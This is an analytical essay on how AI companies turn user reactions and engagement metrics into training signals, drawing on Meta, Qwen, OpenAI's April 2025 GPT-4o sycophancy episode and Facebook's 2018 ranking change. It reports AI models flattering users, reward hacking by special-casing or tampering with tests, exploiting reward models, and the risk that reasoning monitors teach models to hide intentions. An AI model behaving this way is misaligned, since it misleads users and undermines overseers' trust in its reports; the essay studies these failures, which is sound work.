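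*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users who felt manipulated by flattery stopped chatting with it and used it only for practical tasks. Another user said they had come to accept the flattery because they were lonely. If users who object leave without pressing a feedback button, a growing share of the remaining conversations comes from people who don't mind the flattery.

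These studies do not establish that training on user reactions caused the flattery. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, covered in the next section, is more direct evidence.

### Training for hearts and for engagement

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with real users, in which Meta trained versions of its chatbot to earn "love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to messages. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers chose hearts because Meta still had plenty of them, their meaning was clear, and people who gave them were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week.

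The researchers trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether a user would give a response a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same but changing the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

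| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain, about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, is statistically solid, while the 9.7% gain is barely significant. A separate reward model trained on expert annotators' judgments produces the helpfulness score. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% while the model maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with the 16% fall in helpfulness for the version that gained 28%.

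The goodbyes arose because users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which made messages containing "bye" about twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the largest weight on hearts overused sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

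The version with the repetitive goodbyes scored best of the three on the reaction count, so the researchers had to examine its responses to identify this hack. They also found that the heart predictor sometimes penalised justified refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. They concluded that it was mainly useful for tone, and recommended using it to approve releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

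The more cheerful tone may still have been better for some users. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) compared responses that had the same substance but differed in how receptive they were to the user's view. Participants preferred the more receptive responses and were more willing to seek advice from whoever wrote them. The researchers argue that tests for sycophancy may penalise receptiveness by mistake. Counting hearts also doesn't show whether users were responding to receptiveness or to empty cheerfulness.

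Another Meta project made engagement itself the goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive models for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team measured breadth (how regularly people engaged during a test week) and depth (how much they engaged if they did at all). Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch improved on their baselines, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Other qualities did not necessarily suffer. For example, the share of responses that violated instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over the project.

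The team based the main reward on the preferences of trained annotators because it found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. It still used two of these signals to select training examples: whether the user gave a thumbs-up, and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. For this part of the training set, a model wrote several responses to a logged prompt, and the team included the one with the highest predicted score if it passed a threshold.

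The ten-minute rule and the heart reward would probably teach the same model opposite habits. A goodbye makes a heart more likely but presumably makes another message in the next ten minutes less likely, so the heart reward would teach the model to close conversations, while the ten-minute rule would teach it to prolong them. This is an inference from how the two signals work, since the experiments involved different products, but it shows how much a model's behavior can depend on which reaction a company counts.

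One of the eight deployed versions failed. The team's reward model scored it above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic but only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers, and engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the A/B test. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and it now tries to keep the win rate on user-traffic prompts below 65%. Real users did expose a hack here, as Jackson and colleagues would predict, but only because the hack lowered engagement, which was the team's goal. The same test would count a rise in engagement as a success even if it were bad for some users.

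### When user reactions improved the model

Alibaba's Qwen Team, which develops the company's language models, used a model to label users' messages in 125,528 coding sessions (*The Verification Horizon*, 2026). The labelling model had to quote the user's own words as evidence, mark unclear cases as neutral and record separately whether a complaint was fair. Excluding the initial requests, 76.6% of the signals were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied users mostly moved on to the next request. Keeping only praised work would therefore discard nearly everything, while keeping all work without complaints would count silence as approval.

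Ordinary fine-tuning on all the sessions gave an average score of 41.8% on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Excluding the stretches of work that users had complained about lowered the score to 37.2%, and dropping whole sessions that had failed or that users had abandoned brought no significant gain. The team thinks this is because rejected work still contains material worth learning from. Counting rejected work at 80% of the normal weight raised the score to 44.4%, but counting it at 50% lowered it to 35.1%, so the result was sensitive to the weight, which someone had to choose.

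The team did better with a version of KTO that pushes the model away from rejected stretches and towards praised ones. The resulting model solved 59.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, against 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 28.1% against 14.8% on an internal benchmark. These tests check whether the code works, so a model cannot pass them by pleasing a user. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because models could reproduce some solutions from memory. Memory should help both versions about equally, though. The AI judge that scored the new model's behaviour also found that it explained the difficulty to the user more clearly when it failed to solve a problem.

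Chen and colleagues did best with positive examples alone, but the Qwen Team needed the negative ones. One likely reason is that praise was so rare in the Qwen Team's sessions that most of the information was in the complaints.

A model can also learn from a complaint how to improve. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes-or-no answer and then has to insist on "YES or NO only". The paper's method compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its original answer with and without the user's follow-up in its context. Training then encourages the words that the follow-up makes more probable, so the user never has to give a score. But a method like this can only correct what users mention. *UPSHIFT* (2026) also notes that a follow-up may continue the task instead of revising it, or reflect a change in the user's goals.

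Users also reveal preferences without writing anything. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 paid workers as they read a model's responses. Adding this data to a reward model raised its accuracy from 55% to 64% and nearly tripled the relative improvement in response quality when the researchers trained eight models. Such data might show whether a programmer looked at a changed test before accepting it, but the study did not involve coding agents, and few programmers would agree to eye tracking.

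### Selecting on the outcome alone

A company could ignore user reactions and instead check whether each session ended well. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) found that even a perfect check of the outcome may not be enough to avoid all these problems.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model had to write code that treated the faulty test as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. In a system prompt, which comes before the user's request, they instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to write such code. With that prompt, 28% of its responses were hacks.

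The researchers then built a training set with no hacks in it. They sampled ten responses to each problem, selected honest ones and used a language model to remove any remaining hacks. They also inspected the data by hand and caught two or three hacks that the language model had missed. This left 146 examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them without the prompt that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than it had before training. When they kept the prompt during training, hacking fell.

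The formula in the previous section predicts that hacking would disappear, because hacks had an acceptance rate of zero. But the formula assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, while a real model generalises from a few examples. These examples had honest answers, but their reasoning still reflected the prompt. In half of them the reasoning mentioned the tests, in 32% it included an intention to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that a test was wrong. The researchers conclude that the model learned to think about passing the tests without being told to, and that this sometimes led it to hack.

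Among other models trained on the same data, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates of hacking, hacked less. In every case, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. The researchers tested only one kind of coding task, and they consider it almost certain that this effect does not explain hacking in today's frontier models. They also did not try training on the answers without the reasoning, which would test their explanation directly.

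A similar mismatch could arise in product logs. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to get the tests passing by any means. The agent considers skipping a test, decides against it and fixes the bug. The session rightly passes an outcome check. If the company then trained on it without the user's instruction, the model might learn to consider skipping tests when nobody had asked for that. No experiment here has tested this on product logs, but removing context from a session, even for a good reason such as privacy, could change what a model learns from it.

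Ordinary outcome checks are also less accurate than the one Azarbal and colleagues used. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers kept every response from OpenAI's o4-mini that passed an automated test. About 1.2% of the 15,599 responses they kept were hacks, which gave the next model nearly 190 examples to imitate. The Qwen Team found that its coding agent passed the tests in 72.3% of attempts where it retrieved an existing solution, compared with 60.0% overall. A filter based on those tests would probably favour looking up the answer. It might discourage tampering with tests, since only 47.3% of attempts with tampering passed. Differences in task difficulty could explain part of both gaps.

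The Qwen Team responded by checking the quality of the tasks and monitoring what the agent did while solving them. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of problems the agent solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. A company could apply the same idea to user sessions by examining commands and file changes as well as the final result. That would catch the skipped test in the shipping session, but not the suspicious reasoning in the honest solutions that Azarbal and colleagues trained on.

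One of the researchers raised the idea of using a monitor of the model's reasoning as a training signal, but noted that the field treats this as a forbidden technique. The usual worry is that the model would learn to hide its intentions while still acting on them. Filtering out sessions with suspicious reasoning might carry the same risk, because it also acts as a reward.

In later work, Azarbal and colleagues reversed the original method. They generated responses under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trained the model on those responses under more permissive prompts. This teaches the model to behave well in situations where it might otherwise misbehave. A company could do the same with its own system prompt, but it doesn't control the instructions its users write.

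## Who makes the choice inside AI companies

Researchers at Meta chose to count heart reactions, engineers at Cursor chose to count edits that users kept, and Alibaba's Qwen Team chose to give rejected work 80% of its normal weight. The people who trained each model also wrote about it, so they appear to have chosen the selection criteria. A competing claim is that product and growth teams often choose them.

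Almost all the detailed evidence comes from one company, OpenAI, and much of it from employees who spoke to journalists anonymously. It supports part of the claim. Post-training staff appear to write the rules, but product leaders and the chief executive have set goals that the rules are meant to meet, and at least one important launch was decided on the basis of user metrics.

### Five acts of ownership

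Owning the criterion could mean any of five things.

| Act | What it would mean in the running example |
|---|---|
| Setting the target metric | Deciding that the product succeeds when users accept more sessions |
| Proposing a signal | Suggesting that training should use clicks on the accept button |
| Writing the rule | Turning the suggestion into code that keeps every accepted session |
| Setting the weight | Deciding how much accepted sessions count against other data and rewards, such as a reward for honest test reports |
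| Deciding to release | Choosing to give the resulting model to all users |

One person may write the rule that selects training sessions while another decides which versions to release, so the person who writes the rule may have little real choice. Suppose an engineer writes a rule that completely stops the agent from silencing tests. The agent now reports every failing test honestly, and users accept 60% of those sessions, down from 66% in the original log. A manager who releases only versions that raise acceptance would reject the new one, and this requirement limits which rules the engineer can use.

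### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published its own account a week later, but nearly all of it is written as "we", so readers can rarely tell who did what. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

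In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who had joined to work on products and later became head of ChatGPT, told reporters that this was controversial because researchers did not see why usage should matter. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team.

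The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, improvements to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI thought each change looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI does not say who proposed this reward or how much weight it had.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI engineers built many versions of a model with slightly different recipes and narrowed them down to the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these versions to some users in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI also says the A/B tests went well and lists "usage patterns" among the things it measures, but it doesn't mention whether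 users came back daily.

Comparing model versions by how many users return is also a form of selection, applied to whole models instead of single sessions. If someone picks the version with the highest return rate, the model behaviors that bring people back reach every user, even if OpenAI never scored a session by whether the user came back. The pressure is weaker than in direct training because OpenAI had only a handful of versions to choose from.

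The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also had to test HH by hand, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member told the reporters that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says some testers thought the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a channel on Slack, the company's chat software, to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem in chat but didn't record it in the test results. By OpenAI's account, whoever decided on the launch had only a vague complaint to weigh against good numbers, while by the employees' account specialists had already identified the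 fault.

OpenAI says it launched the model HH because users who tried it had responded well, and that launching it was the wrong decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise write that OpenAI gave priority to performance metrics. Neither account names the person who decided. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy at the time, although Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, then began a rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours.

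OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI again gave measured gains more weight than a tone problem it had acknowledged, keeping GG because an earlier version would have lacked its improvements in maths, science and coding.

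On Monday several teams examined how they had made HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they found one cause, which was that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's explanation is more tentative and includes several causes. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift. Memory sometimes made the effects worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

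Changes that work separately can fail when combined. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest response 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and two changes each favour the flattering response by 0.15. With either change alone, the honest response still scores 0.05 higher. With both, it scores 0.10 lower, and training starts to favour flattery. The people who proposed the changes could each show that their own change passed its test, so someone also has to be responsible for the combined effect.

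The choice of signal may also have contributed. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt. A company could ask someone else to judge the conversation, but it would no longer be measuring whether the user liked it.

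The evidence allows only a partial assignment of the five acts in this episode.

| Act | Who performed it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the target metric | Turley and the product team, at least for return rates | Reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, including an interview with Turley |
| Proposing the thumbs reward | Unknown | OpenAI confirms the reward but not whose idea it was |
| Writing the rule | Probably the engineers who built the versions | Inference from the reporting |
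| Setting the weight | Probably the same engineers | Inference, though both accounts agree that the balance was wrong |
| Deciding to release | Unknown, though Turley oversaw the update | OpenAI's own account for the reason, the Times reporting for Turley's role |

### User preferences and growth goals at OpenAI

OpenAI was already training GPT-4o on user reactions before it added the thumbs reward. People involved in the training described a method called LUPO ("local user preference optimization") in a Wall Street Journal story reposted in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two responses, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices.

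Early versions of GPT-4o that had trained heavily on these preferences were hardly better at science or reasoning, so OpenAI had little reason to adopt the method based on tests of ability. But those versions did much better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for one. OpenAI also tracked how many daily users GPT-4o added to ChatGPT, a rise that one person who worked on the model called "a 'wow' bump". The company showed the figures on internal dashboards and promoted them in staff meetings.

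Because of this success, engineers kept using the signals in later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. OpenAI also trained and tested the model on nearly the same measure, because it calculates a "win rate" from side-by-side comparisons like those used in training. One person told the Journal that you could put the preferences into your algorithm and "max out the score".

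In this account, the engineers wrote the rule and chose to keep it without needing an order from a product manager. The dashboards and the leaderboard gave them a reason to keep it. The staff who objected either couldn't stop the engineers or didn't try.

By late 2025, senior leaders were demanding growth. In October, Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Neither newspaper reports that OpenAI used this goal as a training reward, but staff choosing between two versions would have known that their leaders wanted more daily users.

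On 1 December Altman followed with a "code red" memo, which Bloomberg also reported in *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to the Journal story that Low reposted, he gave reaching the top of LM Arena as an example.

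In this memo, the chief executive set a target metric and proposed a type of signal. It is unclear whether engineers changed any rule or weight as a result. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted training after the sycophancy problems to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and testing.

OpenAI also had reasons beyond growth to look at user reactions. Several employees told The Information that earlier upgrades had brought surges in use, but that improvements in the model's intelligence no longer seemed to matter to most ChatGPT users. If so, tests of science and reasoning are poor guides to what most users need, and a company that ignored its users' reactions would miss a lot.

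OpenAI has not always followed user preference. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less inclined to agree with users than GPT-4o. Many users complained that it was cold, and Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

The Journal's sources also describe a long-running split over priorities. Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's product work, and Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wanted more resources for ChatGPT, while researchers put more emphasis on advancing the technology. Executives reportedly overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 so they could improve it. OpenAI denies that the two approaches conflict.

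Executives also influence research by controlling computing power. People interviewed for The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) said that researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for it, and that those not working on language models were often refused or given too little. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, disputed this and said that long-term research still receives most of the company's computing power. If the sources are right, a researcher who wanted to test an alternative to user signals might need approval from the executives who had asked for more of those signals.

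### The people who write the rewards

In August 2025, four months after the HH launch, Chen told staff that the Model Behavior team would join the larger Post Training team. Model Behavior had about 14 researchers, according to *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*, a TechCrunch report that OpenAI confirmed and Ammon News reprinted. The team now reported to Max Schwarzer, the head of post-training. Its founding leader, Joanne Jang, moved to a new research group at OpenAI.

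The move put the team that had criticised HH closer to the people who design rewards. Its members may now be able to spot a bad reward before anyone trains a model on it. They also answer to the manager responsible for the training, which could make it harder for them to object to a finished model.

OpenAI's job advertisements give the clearest picture of who writes the rules, although they describe intended duties rather than particular decisions. In one, OpenAI asks research engineers on its Human Data team to work with researchers and a product manager to find new ways to "capture and weight explicit feedback" and to interpret implicit signals from its products. OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist- Personal AGI, Model Experience* describes a post-training team that is responsible for ChatGPT's default character and shapes it using human data and reward models. The current personality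 and model behaviour team belongs to the same wider group, according to OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*.

These are research and engineering jobs, which is evidence that product staff don't write the criterion. But the researchers share some of the product team's interests. OpenAI's *Agent Post-Training, Personality* role asks staff to study which behaviours create "trust, satisfaction, continued use, and successful outcomes", and to improve the reward models. They work closely with the ChatGPT and coding product teams to turn what they learn about consumers into changes to the model. Another OpenAI post-training role asks staff to "convert product signals into post-training interventions". A researcher who rewards a behaviour because it keeps people using the product is making the same choice a growth team would make.

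OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who manages AI infrastructure, took permanent control of product strategy as the company merged ChatGPT, its coding agent and its developer API into one product team, according to The Key Executives. When Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in 2026, Chen wrote that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, The Next Web reported. If OpenAI follows through, safety staff could influence a reward before training starts, though their role could be anything from giving advice to holding a veto.

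### Meta and other companies

At Meta, product executives and the head of AI research reportedly disagreed over training data. In May 2025 the chief product officer, Chris Cox, announced a new structure for both the AI products team and the unit that built Meta's Llama models, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Product leadership therefore had at least some authority over the people training the models.

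That arrangement changed in June, when Alexandr Wang joined as chief AI officer to lead Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta, *Alexandr Wang*). His team of top researchers, TBD Lab, worked in a separate space beside Mark Zuckerberg's office. Zuckerberg wanted to keep the group away from the company's bureaucracy, two people told the New York Times (Tan, 2025, *Meta’s new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company*).

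According to Sherwood News's summary of the Times reporting, Cox and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wanted Wang's team to train a model on Instagram and Facebook data to improve the company's feeds and advertising. Wang pushed back because he wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first. Meta denied any internal conflict, according to Benzinga.

This dispute was about which data to use and for what purpose, not which chatbot sessions count as good, so it is only indirect evidence about the selection criterion. It suggests that product executives tried to steer training towards business goals and that the research leader had enough standing to argue with them, but it doesn't show that he had the authority to refuse.

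In Meta's project on AI characters, described earlier, the team that trained the models based the main reward on annotators' preferences but measured success by engagement in A/B tests. Meta published this itself, so the example does not depend on anonymous sources.

The Cursor staff who described Composer's live training also explained how the company changed the reward when the agent asked too many questions. This suggests the people training the model control the rule and its weight. The public pages from Anthropic, Google, xAI and GitHub covered earlier are mainly about users' permission. Companies have no particular reason to name an internal team there, so the lack of a named team is not evidence for either side.

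### What disclosure would and would not reveal

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they disclose. The center's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3 and o4-mini, gave OpenAI one of the 20 available points on training data, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out.

OpenAI scored zero for disclosing which of its products supply the most usage data for training, how it tells those products' users about this, and how and why it processes data. It had written that its pipeline "includes rigorous filtering", but the assessors found no substantive information in that statement. It also disclosed nothing about how it divides computing power among the teams that build and release a model.

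A perfect score on Stanford CRFM's questions would not show who is responsible for the selection criterion either. CRFM's example of an acceptable answer on usage data names the developer's chatbot and its social media platform. The example for data processing lists steps such as removing duplicates and keeping only English text. None of the 20 data questions covers who approved a filter or whether anyone objected. A developer that kept sessions because users came back the next day could earn every point without disclosing that rule or which team proposed it.

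### How far the claim holds

Post-training staff at OpenAI probably write the rule for choosing which sessions to train on and set its weight, and published work from Meta and Cursor suggests the same is true at those companies. None of the reporting on OpenAI identifies a growth team that wrote a training rule. The evidence also covers only one company in detail, mostly during 2025, which is too little to show that growth teams often make this choice.

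Lambert gives a reason to doubt even indirect influence. He writes that for leading staff who train model behaviour at AI labs, user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". He considers the HH launch a mistake in training and testing rather than a deliberate attempt to hook users. He published this two days after OpenAI's account and months before the reporting on daily return and LUPO. The dashboards and town-hall meetings make it hard to believe that nobody training GPT-4o thought about usage.

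Even if Lambert is right about most trainers, the influence could still exist, because a trainer can build several versions without thinking about retention and someone else can then choose the one that brings more people back. The reporting on HH fits this pattern, but it doesn't show how much the return rate mattered. Users also preferred HH's responses, and OpenAI mentions only their positive reactions as its reason for launching.

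The claim is therefore stronger for target metrics and launches than for the rule for selecting sessions. The leaders involved include the chief executive as well as product managers. A company could let its alignment staff choose every session in the training set and still see little change if it continued to choose between finished models by how many users returned.

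## Whether teams with growth targets should define success

Leaders who want more daily users may have good reasons for wanting them, so their influence over training is not in itself a fault. The argument for giving somebody else a say goes as follows:

1. A team that answers for a metric will tend to err in that metric's favour.
2. Some harms do not appear in the metric.
3. People outside the team cannot see the choice unless the company gives them access.
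4. So someone who does not answer for that metric should have a say in the choice.

The conclusion also depends on the extra person catching enough errors to justify the delay and not introducing worse ones.

The argument concerns conflicts of interest and does not accuse anyone of bad faith. A referee whose daughter plays for one of the teams has a conflict of interest even if every call is right, because the referee has to judge fairly while hoping for a particular result. A common remedy is separation of duties, which divides a task so that nobody is the only check on a decision they stand to gain from.

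### Facebook's change of 2018

Social media companies had to decide which user reactions count as success long before AI companies did. Facebook's decision is unusually well documented because employees leaked internal papers. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that Facebook's News Feed, the stream of posts users see, would favour posts that start conversations. The company called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

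Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said research showed that interacting with friends was better for people than passively watching videos. Facebook also had a commercial reason for the metric. Users were commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017, and the company drew up the metric that December, according to internal documents described in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*.

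*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) lists the points Facebook gave to each type of interaction. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how the people knew each other. Before these adjustments, four significant comments from an argument scored more than 100 likes (120 points to 100).

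In tests that August, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. That summer, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users, and many said their feeds had got worse.

Facebook cites a fall in time spent on the platform as evidence of its good intentions. Its *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong* (2020) puts the fall at 50 million hours a day and attributes it to the 2018 change. But Huddleston's *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (2018) reported that figure on 31 January. Mosseri had said that same month that the updates would arrive over the next few months, so the new points can hardly explain all of the fall.

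Facebook's integrity teams, which work on the quality and trustworthiness of content, found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. One Polish political party told Facebook researchers that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that data scientists also found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and low-quality news.

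Reason objected that users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times, so the ranking mostly rewarded affection. That is true of the feed as a whole, but angry reactions still raised the ranking of posts that attracted mainly anger.

Integrity staff proposed many changes. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) and *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describe several that the two later articles do not.

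| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reduce the spread of posts favoured by a small group of hyperactive users ("Sparing Sharing") | Zuckerberg approved it but cut its weight by 80% |
| Stop boosting posts that seem likely to travel down long chains of reshares | Facebook did this for civic and health posts in spring 2020, but Zuckerberg resisted extending it widely |
| Count angry reactions for less | The idea failed in 2019, and Facebook cut their weight to zero in September 2020 |
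| Demote posts that users would consider "bad for the world" | The first version reduced how often people opened Facebook, so the company approved a weaker one |
| Suppress clickbait about politics more than other clickbait | An internal review stopped it |

Facebook judged two of these fixes partly by how much they might reduce engagement. Anna Stepanov, who led the team proposing the change to reshares, wrote after a meeting with Zuckerberg that Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, the metric that staff suspected of causing the harm, could therefore block a change meant to reduce that harm. The summary of the "bad for the world" test, which The New York Times reviewed, described the results as good except for the drop in visits.

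Facebook's angry reaction is a different case. A staff member recorded that the 2019 proposal failed because of caution about treating emotions differently, not because of engagement. When Facebook finally set the reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not change.

Facebook disputed the conclusions reporters drew from this. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, called the claim that Facebook ignored inconvenient research "just plain false" and argued that the drawbacks of some fixes outweigh their benefits. Rosen (2020), in *Investments to Fight Polarization*, listed measures the company had taken, some at the expense of revenue. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an internal Facebook memo, pointed out that polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media and has fallen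 in some countries where social media use is high.

Clegg is right that a researcher's proposal can be a bad idea, and leaked documents are not a random sample. But the argument for an independent say is about who weighs the trade-offs, which his reply doesn't address. The memo rebuts the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarization, whereas the integrity teams' findings were about which posts the ranking rewarded.

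Most of the evidence that the 2018 points rewarded anger comes from Facebook's own staff, because outside research gives limited help. Nieman Lab (2021) describes a 2019 report which found that the 2018 change had pushed up articles on divisive topics and that angry reactions dominated many pages. A New York University study found that, among partisan publishers, those that regularly posted misinformation got the most engagement before the 2020 election, but it did not compare ranking systems. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), which uses nearly a decade of data on reactions to news, notes that the effect of one change is hard to isolate because Facebook often introduces changes gradually and during major events, and because users and algorithms influence each other.

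### How ranking posts differs from training a model

A ranking system chooses among posts that people have written, while training changes what the model writes. Publishers on Facebook had to notice that anger worked and then decide to use it. Training directly makes the rewarded behaviour more likely, without any such decision.

Changes to ranking are also easier to undo than changes to a trained model. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook quickly capped the weight on live videos at 60 times normal, down from as much as 600. An AI company can change a reward just as quickly, but the model's learned behavior remains until the company retrains or replaces the model. Replacing it with an older version also discards unrelated improvements, and OpenAI limited its rollback of GPT-4o because of this concern.

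AI companies have some advantages over Facebook. They can combine user reactions with rewards for correctness, and a coding agent's work is easier to check than a post's effect on society. For example, anyone who reads the log carefully can see a skipped test. The Facebook case is therefore good evidence about how a company handles objections to its main metric, but weaker evidence about how much damage a training signal will do.

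### Why an honest team errs towards its metric

Krishna Gade, who managed engineering for Facebook's News Feed from 2016 to 2018, described how this can happen unintentionally. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) reports that his engineers received alerts every few days when likes or comments fell, and then looked for the cause. They A/B tested each new model and discarded it if engagement fell too far.

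Suppose a team makes 100 mistakes in its selection criteria, of which 50 raise acceptance and 50 lower it. Staff get an alert when acceptance falls, so they find and fix 80% of the mistakes that lower it. They investigate rises less thoroughly and fix only 20% of the mistakes that cause them. That leaves 10 mistakes that lower acceptance and 40 that raise it, even though everyone wanted to fix them all.

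Companies can reply that they judge teams on more than one metric. Meta (2023) told the US Senate that its staff have goals for safety, security and the prevalence of objectionable content as well as engagement, and that it would not consider a team successful if it increased both engagement and problematic content. Having several goals reduces the bias if each goal has its own alert and affects people's pay. But when a senator asked who decides when growth and integrity metrics conflict, Meta did not name anyone.

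Product staff also know users best, and an outsider could easily make the criterion worse. Product staff may know, for example, that programmers close the window when the agent asks a question because the question appears where they don't look. An alignment researcher might take the same data as proof that users dislike honesty. This is a good reason for product staff to propose signals and explain them, but it doesn't remove the bias, because knowing users well doesn't make anyone investigate a welcome result more carefully.

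### Whether harm eventually shows up in retention

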